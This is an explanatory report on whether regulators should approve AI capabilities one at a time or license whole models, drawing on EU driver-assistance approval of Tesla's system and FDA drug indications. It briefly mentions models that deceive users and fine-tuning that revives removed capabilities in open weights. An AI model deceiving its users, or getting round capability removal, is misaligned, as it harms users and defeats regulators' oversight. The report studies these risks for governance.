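# Should regulators approve individual AI capabilities or whole models?

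## What is the difference between approving a capability and approving a model?

Many countries require a regulator's approval before a new aircraft or medicine goes on sale. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) borrow this idea. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving the most advanced AI models, lists researchers, policymakers and the heads of AI companies among the idea's public supporters. Any such scheme must define what the approval covers. A regulator could approve an AI system one capability at a time, much as vehicle authorities approve separate driver-assistance features and drug agencies approve a medicine for particular illnesses. It could also issue a single licence for the whole model. The question became a practical one in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic.

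A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task. A programmer might ask it to write a payment page for a website, a security tester might ask it to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in a finished program, and a biologist might ask it why one strain of a virus spreads faster than another. All three use the same model, and the skills overlap. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ability to write and debug code is also useful for finding vulnerabilities, and that finding them may help defenders more than attackers if defenders patch quickly enough. In a competition described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

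### What a regulator could approve

A regulator could approve this model's capabilities individually. It might permit the model to write code and answer textbook questions about viruses, but not to find vulnerabilities. Permission would then depend on the kind of task, regardless of who asks or why.

Under approval by use, regulators instead approve each purpose the model serves. A hospital might get permission to summarise patient notes with the model, while an employer would need separate permission to rank job applicants, though both tasks use the same ability to read and condense text. Advocates argue that use-based rules leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that such rules are less burdensome in practice. They examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments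 wherever AI materially affected people's access to jobs, loans or other services. On their reading, it might have covered an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert. They also argue that some dangers, such as a model that deceives its users, arise during training, and that users can do little about them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, questions whether regulators have to choose between regulating uses and regulating the technology, since products in many fields are already regulated at several stages of their life.

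A regulator could instead approve the whole model. It would assess everything it can find out about the model and then issue or refuse one licence, which would cover code, vulnerabilities and virology alike unless it carried conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a model is a poor unit for judging risk, because performance increasingly depends on the software around the model and on the computing power it gets while answering.

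They prefer to regulate the developer and suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Rules for the company can also address hazards that don't belong to any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. But someone would still have to write a rule on whether a particular model may search for vulnerabilities.

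*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) ties the choice to the regulator's aim. If the regulator is worried about misuse of a dual-use capability (one with both good and harmful uses), test results for that capability may be the right basis for a rule. If the regulator is worried that too much of the economy depends on one model, the number of commercial users is more informative.

### Models, systems and capabilities

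Here, a model is a trained neural network. Its weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and they largely determine what it produces for a given input. Qwen3-8B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about eight billion weights. People use a system, which is the model together with the software, tools, filters and access rules around it. ChatGPT is a system, and in 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5.

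In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found existing definitions of both terms ambiguous and inconsistent. They propose using training to separate the two. The model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them, while the operator's standing instructions, the database the model retrieves information from and the user interface belong to the system. A filter is hard to classify because it may contain trained parameters of its own.

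Legal orders can apply to the system when the problem is in the model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that this remedy applied to the system, though the data may already have shaped the model's weights.

A capability is a kind of task that a model can do, whether or not anyone intended it to. A use is the purpose for which someone uses the system. If a bank and a thief both use a model to search the bank's software for flaws, they are putting the same capability to different uses.

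People can change how much of a capability they get from a model. Prompting means giving the model an input, and small changes to that input, such as adding a request to think step by step, can improve its answers to hard problems. Elicitation is the broader practice of drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A tester might, for example, give the model a calculator and a search engine before setting it a problem. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. Developers might use articles labelled by propaganda technique to make the model better at spotting propaganda.

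A safety classifier, by contrast, is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it classifies as dangerous. It might allow the biologist's question about why a strain spreads but block a request for help making it spread faster. Such a classifier protects a hosted model, which runs on the company's computers and is used over the internet. But anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Qwen3-8B, and run it without the developer's classifier.

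### Approval before release and remedies after harm

*Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Liability and recall apply later. A recall takes the product back, and liability makes a company answer in court for harm, which may encourage care beforehand. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, relied on liability alongside mandatory safety plans. It would have let the attorney general seek damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

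The history of American drug law illustrates the difference. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sent out 633 crates of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that had been tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration assigned nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. A 1938 law then required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

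*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points at which a regulator could require approval: before training, before the release of weights, and before outside access through an API, the interface by which other software calls a hosted model. A company that hosts its model can withdraw it or tighten its filters within hours, so a recall can still be partly effective. Open weights have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, because people can copy and pass them on indefinitely. Misuse of downloaded weights is also harder to trace, which weakens liability. The case for requiring approval beforehand is therefore strongest for open-weight releases.

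### Permission lists and prohibition lists

An approval scheme also needs a default for anything it doesn't list. One option is a permission list, which forbids everything not on it. American chemicals law works roughly this way. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, by the legal research group LawAI, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of known substances, and anyone who wants to manufacture a substance missing from it needs a licence. A prohibition list instead allows anything it doesn't ban. The EU AI Act contains such a list, which bans practices such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people.

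Capability-specific approval works like a permission list, because it specifies what the system may do and forbids or restricts the rest. A whole-model licence works like a prohibition list, because once it is granted, people may use everything the model can do except what the licence excludes. The licensing requirement itself works like a permission list for models, since developers may release only those with a licence. Use-based rules can take either form. Approving a developer leaves its products unrestricted unless further rules apply to them.

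Suppose that a month after release, users discover that the model can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, a capability nobody had tested. Under a prohibition list, this capability is lawful until the regulator adds it, while under a permission list it is unlawful from the first day. The model can still imitate voices under a permission list, so the regulator needs some way to stop people from using the capability. The permission list would also forbid a harmless unexpected capability, such as translating a rare language, until someone applied for approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar worry about use-based rules, which they think can write today's assumptions into law and shut out beneficial ideas.

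### What capability-specific approval needs

Three conditions have to hold before a regulator can enforce approval of this kind:

- **Measurement:** testers can define the capability and measure it.
- **Separation:** the developer can separate it from the system's other capabilities, so that the permitted ones work and the forbidden ones do not.
- **Persistence:** the separation survives after release.

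A conventional product usually meets these conditions. Engineers specify what a lane-keeping feature in a car should do, and testers can check it on a track. The maker can leave it out and still sell a working car, and a driver can't get the feature to park the car by talking to it. Medicines meet the conditions less fully. Trials measure a drug's effect on a given illness, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that makers rarely do anything that makes a drug riskier once it is on the market. But the same pill acts on anyone who swallows it, so keeping approved uses separate from unapproved ones depends on labels, doctors and pharmacists.

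A general model's capabilities are hard to measure because training produces abilities that nobody specified. Anderljung and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test for every task at which a model might excel. They described language models that improved quite suddenly at tasks as varied as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though other researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. LawAI says that capabilities are far harder to measure than the computing power used in training, and that testers generally cannot measure them until training is over. A named capability can still be measured. The 77% in the vulnerability competition, for example, is a measurement of one agent under one set of conditions. It is harder to show that a capability is absent, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not draw it out.

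Separating capabilities is difficult because skills overlap. Writing secure code and attacking code both require an understanding of how code fails. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines the task as modifying a model to meet two limits at once. The damage to the abilities worth keeping must not exceed a bound, ε. The score on the removed task must not exceed a threshold, τ, even after an attacker who holds the weights has used a given budget to try to restore the capability. Meeting only one limit is easy, since an unmodified model meets the first and a model whose abilities have all been ruined meets the second.

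Separate approvals can also miss risks that arise from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own assessment, but using them together would create a serious risk.

A model's abilities do not stay fixed at release. Fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools can all help people get more out of it. A capability that seems to have gone may also return. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin layer over the underlying capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive what the layer hid. How much this matters to a regulator depends on who holds the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would assess a hosted model as the provider runs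 it, with its safeguards in place, and an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning. Under this approach, a model could fall below a danger threshold when hosted but exceed it if its weights were released.

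## How are driver-assistance features approved one at a time?

Before a carmaker can sell a new design in the European Union, the vehicle authority of a member state has to certify that it meets the rules, a process called type approval. The authority examines technical documents and a sample vehicle from the maker, and its approval covers every car built to the same design. Authorities approve parts and systems as well as whole vehicles. RDW, the Dutch authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year and treats driver assistance as one of the components it assesses.

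Many of the technical rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments negotiate common vehicle regulations. These regulations are part of the EU's approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation, according to an EU law on EUR-Lex.

### From Regulation 79 to Regulation 171

UN Regulation 79 sets specific requirements for each use case of automated steering. That works while regulators can describe each function in advance, but carmakers began to offer systems that went beyond the listed cases. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers these with more general rules for driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which steer the car and control its speed continuously while the driver supervises and remains responsible. These are level 2 systems on the industry's scale of automation. The driver may stop watching the road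 only from level 3 upwards.

Regulation 171 divides a system into features, each "a specific DCAS capability" that assists the driver in defined traffic scenarios and circumstances and within stated boundaries. When applying for approval, the maker fills in a table of features, which is in effect a list of permissions. The features include keeping the car in its lane, several kinds of lane change, and other manoeuvres such as turning at a junction or driving round a roundabout. For each one, the maker enters a minimum and maximum speed, any preconditions (such as lane width, time of day or weather), and whether it works on highways, on other roads or on both.

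The authority assesses each feature individually but issues a single approval, which covers the assistance system as fitted to that type of vehicle. It also has to be satisfied that the features work safely together. A cheaper version of the car with fewer features falls under the same approval.

### How an approval under Regulation 171 works

The maker first declares the system's boundaries, the conditions within which each feature is designed to work. The system must try to detect when it has reached a boundary. If it has crossed one, it must stop assisting in a controlled way and tell the driver. The maker must also list the boundaries that the car's sensors can't detect and convince the authority that this limitation doesn't make the system unsafe.

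General requirements apply to every system, and many of them concern the driver's attention. At speeds above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds, and it must intensify the warning within another three. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within another ten seconds, or about 18 seconds after the driver looked away.

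Particular features must meet further requirements. A car may not change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and it normally has to signal for at least three seconds before it starts to move over. It must be designed not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s². On roads open to pedestrians and cyclists, it may change lanes only if it can avoid putting them at risk of a collision. The original version left the paragraph on system-initiated lane changes blank, to be written later.

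Not every requirement is equally strict. The regulation uses three forms of words to mark the difference:

| Wording | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" | The system must always comply, including in every relevant test | Switch on only after a deliberate action by the driver |
| "shall aim to" | The system should generally comply, but circumstances may prevent it | Respect right-of-way rules |
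| "shall be designed to" | Tests alone cannot settle the matter, so the authority examines the design | Respond to traffic lights and stop signs |

If a system does not meet one of the two softer kinds of requirement during the assessment, the maker must explain why and show that the system is still free of unreasonable risk. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a manually driven car in comparable situations.

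UNECE combines several methods of assessment because no authority can test every situation directly. The authority audits the maker's safety management and its analysis of what could go wrong. It tests some of the declared functions and simulates a failure in at least one component to see how the system reacts. It also tests the system on a track and on public roads, and can accept simulations if the maker shows that they are credible.

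If a car leaves the factory with the hardware and software for an assistance function, the audit requires the carmaker to declare that function, even if it is disabled. The function must go through the assessment before anyone uses it, so the carmaker can't quietly activate it later.

After approval, the maker must notify the authority of any crash it learns of in which someone needed medical help or an airbag went off, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. At least once a year, it must also report on the system's performance, covering distance driven, system failures, how often the car took over from an unresponsive driver, and the share of distance driven with the speed set above the limit.

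The approval is tied to particular software. The maker assigns an identification number, the R171SWIN, to the software relevant to the approval, and the approval form records it. When the maker changes the approved type, it must notify the authority, which can update the paperwork, extend the approval with or without further tests, or require a new approval.

### The 2025 and 2026 amendments

UNECE has extended the list of permitted features in stages. Amendments known as the 01 series took effect in September 2025, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament. The amendments cover cars that can start manoeuvres by themselves or be driven hands-free on motorways.

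The next set, the 02 series, permits manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on the wheel on all other roads, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation. A UN committee adopted the series in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Such amendments enter into force unless enough countries object within six months of being notified, according to the European Commission (2025). That period had not ended by early December 2026, and the Dutch ministry expected the new rules to apply from December or January.

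Some governments doubted whether the evidence justified this pace. In minutes included with UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked whether anyone had shown the earlier versions to be safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds use cases and isn't meant to repair safety defects in the previous one. Norway's representative worried that the new permissions would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. A further proposal, UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), would originally have allowed hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. China objected that this category didn't fit its road classification. The working party amended the proposal in May and sent it for a vote in November.

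### Tesla's approval and the Article 39 exemption

Tesla's FSD Supervised, which the company now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, does more than either set of amendments allows. It steers, changes lanes, turns at junctions and navigates roundabouts, on and off the motorway, and the driver can watch with both hands off the wheel. RDW approved it on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing.

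RDW could do this because Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets national authorities approve technology that existing rules don't fit. The maker has to explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules and present test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. The approval is provisional at first and applies only in the country that granted it, although other member states may choose to recognise it. BMW and Ford received exemptions for driver-assistance systems in 2024, and regulators have since written rules that cover those systems.

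In Tesla's *Article 39*, a public summary of its evidence, the company lists five exemptions that it requested from the 2025 version of Regulation 171. It wanted the system to be able to:

- start manoeuvres by itself on highways without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided a camera can monitor them;
- do the same on other roads;
- start manoeuvres even if the driver seems inattentive or a warning is showing;
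- corner with more sideways acceleration than the regulation allows;
- exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to match surrounding traffic.

*ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), by two RDW officials, describes how the authority handles such a request. RDW compares the technology with the existing regulation, defines the exemptions the technology needs, and checks the evidence for each one in simulation, on the track and on the road. The outcome is a type approval with exemptions. Under this procedure, the exempted behaviour is approved under Article 39, while the rest of the system, including the duty to report on its performance, still falls under Regulation 171. RDW has tightened that duty, so Tesla must for now report every month instead of every year.

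### What the tests measured

In Tesla's largest dataset, from North America, cars using FSD Supervised had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. If owners tend to switch the system on when driving is easy, it will look safer than it is.

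Tesla's engineers drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one collision per 264,000 miles. Trained engineers may also intervene sooner than ordinary owners would. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. The pass rate for roundabouts was 98.9% of 6,974 tests, or roughly 75 failures.

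RDW also did its own testing. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, along with data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands, an average of only about 600 kilometres per car, with no "relevant incidents".

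### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

ETSC disputes that the approval shows any safety benefit. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it cites research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those that mandatory technologies, such as automatic emergency braking, already prevent. It asked RDW to publish the evidence for its statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety.

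Article 39, however, requires equivalent safety, not a benefit, so ETSC's objection is partly a complaint about the legal test. RDW's wording has moved towards equivalence. In April it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, and in June it called it "at least as safe". But RDW still has to show equivalence, and outsiders can't check its conclusion without the data. RDW replies that it verified how Tesla collected its figures, had its own data experts review the statistics, and cannot always disclose details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information.

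The secrecy became a political issue in June, when Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety figures. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that the figures were open to question but that RDW hadn't used them in its decision, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen De Hoop*. He declined to promise parliament the full data.

ETSC's second worry is that drivers will come to trust the system too much. *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), its letter to transport ministers, asks how RDW assessed this risk over months of ordinary use, and points out that American investigators linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. RDW answers that the car monitors the driver strictly and continuously. A camera can establish where a driver is looking, but according to Regulation 171 itself, such monitoring can't directly detect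 whether the driver's mind is wandering. The Dutch record of 600 kilometres per car is also too short to show how drivers' trust changes over months of use.

American regulators are investigating whether the US version of Tesla's system runs red lights and fails to warn drivers when its cameras are impaired. RDW says the US and European versions are not comparable. If so, any faults in the US version may not exist in the European one, but Tesla's North American collision figures are also weak evidence of how safe the European version is. RDW says it based its assessment on data from cars driven in Europe.

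### The speed margin and the EU vote

Governments disagreed most sharply about speed. Drivers could initially set the system to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, which meant up to 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. The original Regulation 171 doesn't let drivers set a default margin above the limit. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, reports that the margin was justified on the grounds that the system sometimes misreads the limit and that a car that strictly obeys the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers don't. Traficom also notes that the setting makes deliberate speeding possible. GoAuto (2026) reported that the Swedish Transport Administration wanted the function removed and recommended voting against approval if it wasn't.

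In November Tesla conceded most of this. RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The system's limit on the same 80 km/h road is now 88 km/h. The margin also returns to zero whenever the car starts, drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention come earlier (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

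Jakobi reports that twelve EU countries, most recently Italy, had recognised the Dutch approval by 2 December. Germany was not among them, although its transport minister had backed EU-wide approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The responsible committee was next due to meet on 15 December, after two earlier meetings had ended without a vote (Reuters, 2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*). The European Commission was preparing a draft decision for that meeting, but according to Jakobi it said that everyone involved still thought further technical changes were needed. If the draft fails, Jakobi writes, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

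If the committee approves the exemption, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer will be able to use the adapted rules. Other governments therefore have reason to examine a single company's exemption closely.

### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. Tesla can therefore release software updates in the United States without prior approval (Electrek, 2026). American drivers get new features sooner, but they are also exposed to any faults that advance testing would have found.

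The American system is stronger than Europe's after release. Manufacturers must report crashes involving assisted driving to a national agency, which can investigate them and order recalls. Europe has no equivalent central body. ETSC asked who would investigate a serious crash in a country that had only recognised the Dutch approval. At a meeting in July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring reports for such countries. RDW answered that if a situation arose in one of them, it would discuss it with that country's authorities (ETSC, 2026). This answer leaves open who would lead a crash investigation and whether the public would learn the result.

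### Why feature approval works for cars, and where it strains

The Tesla case meets the three conditions for capability-specific approval better than a general AI model would, partly because Tesla controls what software runs in its cars. Regulation 171 also requires makers to guard against unauthorised modification, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it. The identification number lets an authority check whether a car is running the approved software.

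A driver-assistance system also has a bounded task. It controls steering, braking and acceleration, and the vehicle's speed and sideways acceleration are easy to measure. Engineers can list the manoeuvres the system might attempt, but no developer could complete a similar list for a general-purpose model.

Finally, the car can keep a feature switched off. Under Regulation 171, a feature may become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the monitoring works, and the system has detected no relevant fault or breach of its boundaries. After repeated inattention, the system must stay unavailable until the next start. This control can be precise. In the November changes, for example, RDW and Tesla reduced one permission, the speed margin, but left lane changes and roundabouts available.

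These advantages weaken when one neural network does all the driving. Older systems have separate parts for perceiving the road, planning a path and carrying it out. Tesla's "end-to-end" network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that holding such a system to specific limits is sometimes impractical, and that traditional tests suit it poorly because they depend on repeatable behaviour. Traficom says some of the individual exemptions exist because the rules assume separate functions, whereas Tesla's system operates as a single entity.

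Regulators can still place limits around the network. Ordinary software can cap the car's speed or require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, whatever the network has learned. Rules that depend on how the network interprets the road are much harder to enforce. The original Regulation 171, for example, bars a system from proposing a manoeuvre across lane markings that the car may not cross. ETSC reports that drivers in the Netherlands have filmed Tesla's system crossing solid lines. The network has no separate line-crossing component that an engineer could remove. Tesla can retrain the network, but changing how it performs one manoeuvre may alter how it performs others. An update that improves how the car handles roundabouts could affect lane changes that RDW has already tested. RDW therefore assesses how software updates affect the exemptions. The more the features share a network, the closer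 that assessment comes to examining the whole system again.

For driverless cars, regulators have already moved toward assessing the whole automated driving system. The global rules that UNECE adopted in June 2026 rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system as a whole poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

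## What do drug indications control, and what do they leave to doctors?

Regulators approve medicines one purpose at a time, even though a drug company can't switch off one effect of a pill the way a carmaker can switch off one driving feature. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for an indication, meaning a particular condition in a particular group of patients.

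Regulators approve drugs for stated uses partly because of the law. The 1938 act that followed the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths dealt only with safety. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that new drugs work. That evidence has to concern a stated use, because a drug can only be shown to work for a particular purpose.

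### How FDA approves an indication

A company usually tests a drug in stages, first in a small number of people to find a tolerable dose, then in patients with the condition, and finally in larger trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Before approval, the company has to show that the drug is safe and effective for the purpose it proposes, according to FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*. "Safe" means that FDA has judged the benefits for that use to outweigh the risks, so a safe drug can still have side effects. Doctors and patients might accept nausea and hair loss from a cancer drug but not from a hay fever tablet, so a favourable judgement for one condition doesn't carry over to another.

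FDA also approves the label, which sets out the drug's indications, doses, warnings and known side effects. To add an indication later, the company normally submits a supplement to its original application, with evidence for the new use.

Semaglutide, made by the Danish company Novo Nordisk, has been through this process many times. It imitates a gut hormone that affects both blood sugar and appetite. FDA first approved it in December 2017, under the name Ozempic, to improve blood-sugar control in adults with type 2 diabetes, based on trials in people with that disease (Novo Nordisk, 2017). The company already had evidence that the drug protected the heart (Caffrey, 2017), but the first indication covered only blood sugar, and FDA didn't add one for heart disease until 2020.

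| Year | Product | What FDA approved it for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ozempic, weekly injection of 0.5 or 1 mg | Blood-sugar control in adults with type 2 diabetes |
| 2020 | Ozempic | Reducing the risk of major cardiovascular events in adults with type 2 diabetes and heart disease |
| 2021 | Wegovy, weekly injection of 2.4 mg | Weight management |
| 2024 | Wegovy | Reducing cardiovascular risk in patients with overweight or obesity |
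| 2025 | Ozempic | Slowing kidney disease in patients with type 2 diabetes |
| 2025 | Semaglutide tablets | Reducing cardiovascular risk in type 2 diabetes; weight management, at a higher dose |
| 2026 | Weekly injection of 7.2 mg | Weight management |

Ozempic and Wegovy contain the same molecule. According to AJMC's *FDA Clears Semaglutide for Weight Loss When Used With Diet, Exercise*, the weight-loss indication covers adults with a body mass index of at least 30, or at least 27 with a weight-related condition such as high blood pressure. The later approvals appear in *Ozempic FDA Approval History*, in Citeline's *Novo Nordisk’s Semaglutide Achieves ‘Cardiodiabesity’ Label* and in a summary by the Medicines Patent Pool.

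Novo Nordisk needed new evidence even to get a larger dose approved for an existing purpose. Before FDA approved the 7.2 mg injection in March 2026, the company ran a 72-week trial in which 1,407 adults with obesity received that dose, the older 2.4 mg dose or a placebo. It ran a parallel trial in about 512 people who also had diabetes (AJMC, 2026).

This record is encouraging for a regulator interested in capabilities, because each approval covers a defined use. Researchers can measure the result in the patients concerned, but difficulties begin once the drug reaches a pharmacy.

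### What doctors may do with an approved drug

An indication restricts what the manufacturer may claim about a drug, but doctors may still prescribe it for other uses, such as Ozempic for weight loss in a patient without diabetes. This is called off-label use, which also includes prescribing an unapproved dose or treating an age group that the label leaves out. According to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, federal law doesn't restrict how physicians use an approved product, and FDA has no authority to allow or forbid off-label use.

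Off-label prescribing is common. The standard figures come from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006), which used a 2001 national survey of American doctors. For 160 commonly prescribed drugs, it sorted each pairing of drug and diagnosis into one of three groups: approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with limited or no support. Off-label use made up 21% of the total, or about 150 million mentions of a drug. Of that off-label use, 73% had little or no scientific support (confidence interval 61% to 84%), so roughly 15% of all use in the sample was both off-label and poorly supported.

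Both the rate of off-label use and the support for it varied widely among drugs. Doctors used gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, off-label 83% of the time. Only 4% of the off-label use of psychiatric drugs had strong support. Diabetes drugs were the only class in which supported off-label use was more common than unsupported use.

These figures are 25 years old. AHRQ's *Off-Label Drugs*, a page from the federal agency for healthcare research, gives a similar rate of one in five prescriptions, but it may repeat the older estimate. Weak evidence also doesn't prove that a treatment fails. Often nobody has paid for a trial, especially if the drug is old and cheap, or if the patients are children and a trial would be hard to justify. Still, the figures show that an indication does little to determine how doctors use a drug. FDA requires trials before a company can advertise a drug for a purpose, but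 doctors prescribe drugs for many purposes that nobody has properly tested.

### Policing what companies say

An indication limits what the manufacturer can claim about a drug, so its effect depends on how strictly the government polices promotion. Prosecutors can bring misbranding charges against a company that promotes an unapproved use, and the government can sue to recover what public health insurance paid for the resulting prescriptions. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18, a use the FDA had not approved. The company paid $3 billion in the wider settlement.

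Later that year, a federal appeals court in New York narrowed this power on free-speech grounds. In *United States v. Caronia*, it overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted a narcolepsy drug for other conditions. The majority held that the government could not prosecute drug companies or their staff simply for speech that promotes a lawful off-label use. The decision doesn't protect false or misleading claims, and it binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In 2015, a New York judge relied on it to let Amarin give doctors truthful information about an unapproved use of its fish-oil drug.

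The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* notes that Congress has permitted companies to share some clinical information about unapproved uses. It also lists other ideas, including better data collection and linking insurance coverage to evidence. Insurers can already discourage an off-label prescription by refusing to pay for it, so they have a say over individual uses and FDA does not.

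### Drugs that need more than a prescription

FDA also controls the distribution of some dangerous drugs. Since 2007 it has had explicit authority to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), which can limit who may prescribe, dispense and receive a drug.

FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, under an early version of this arrangement. Prescribers and pharmacies must be certified, and patients must enrol. Patients who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Pharmacists need an authorisation each time they dispense the drug, and can dispense no more than four weeks' supply at a time.

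Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne that can also cause birth defects, has had a similar programme called iPLEDGE since 2006. Its central database connects prescribers, pharmacies and patients, so a pharmacist can check that the patient has met the conditions. But when iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients and pharmacists couldn't get into their accounts, and some patients had to interrupt their treatment through no fault of their own.

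Even restricted distribution programmes control who gets a drug more than what it is prescribed for. Many doctors prescribed thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, before the FDA approved that use in 2006. They could because the programme's checks concern exposure during pregnancy, which is equally dangerous whatever illness the patient has. Restricted distribution therefore suits a hazard that is present in every use of a drug, but it does much less to ensure that a particular use works.

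### Intended use in medical software

FDA also regulates medical devices, including some software, and the key concept there is intended use. A product's labelling and marketing still do much to determine whether it counts as a device, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a JD Supra commentary on guidance that FDA revised in January 2026. Two programs with the same abilities can therefore have a different legal status if one maker markets its program for diagnosing disease and the other for general wellness advice.

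Congress has excluded several kinds of software from FDA device regulation, including tools for hospital administration and for healthy living. It also excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations (Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). This last exemption relies on a trained professional who can catch the software's mistakes.

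A stated use can be broad or narrow. FDA guidance from 1998 covers device makers that have clearance for a general use and want to claim a specific one. Suppose FDA has cleared a laser for cutting soft tissue, and the maker wants to advertise it for removing a certain kind of tumour. The agency considers, among other things, whether the specific use adds risk, how much doctors already know about it, and whether it needs a different measure of success. The maker may have to submit new evidence. Language models raise the same problem, since permission to answer health questions could be read to include telling someone how much insulin to take.

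Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, but its technology may differ as long as the difference doesn't raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness.

Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022 because software changes more often than physical devices such as catheters. In its application, a device maker describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

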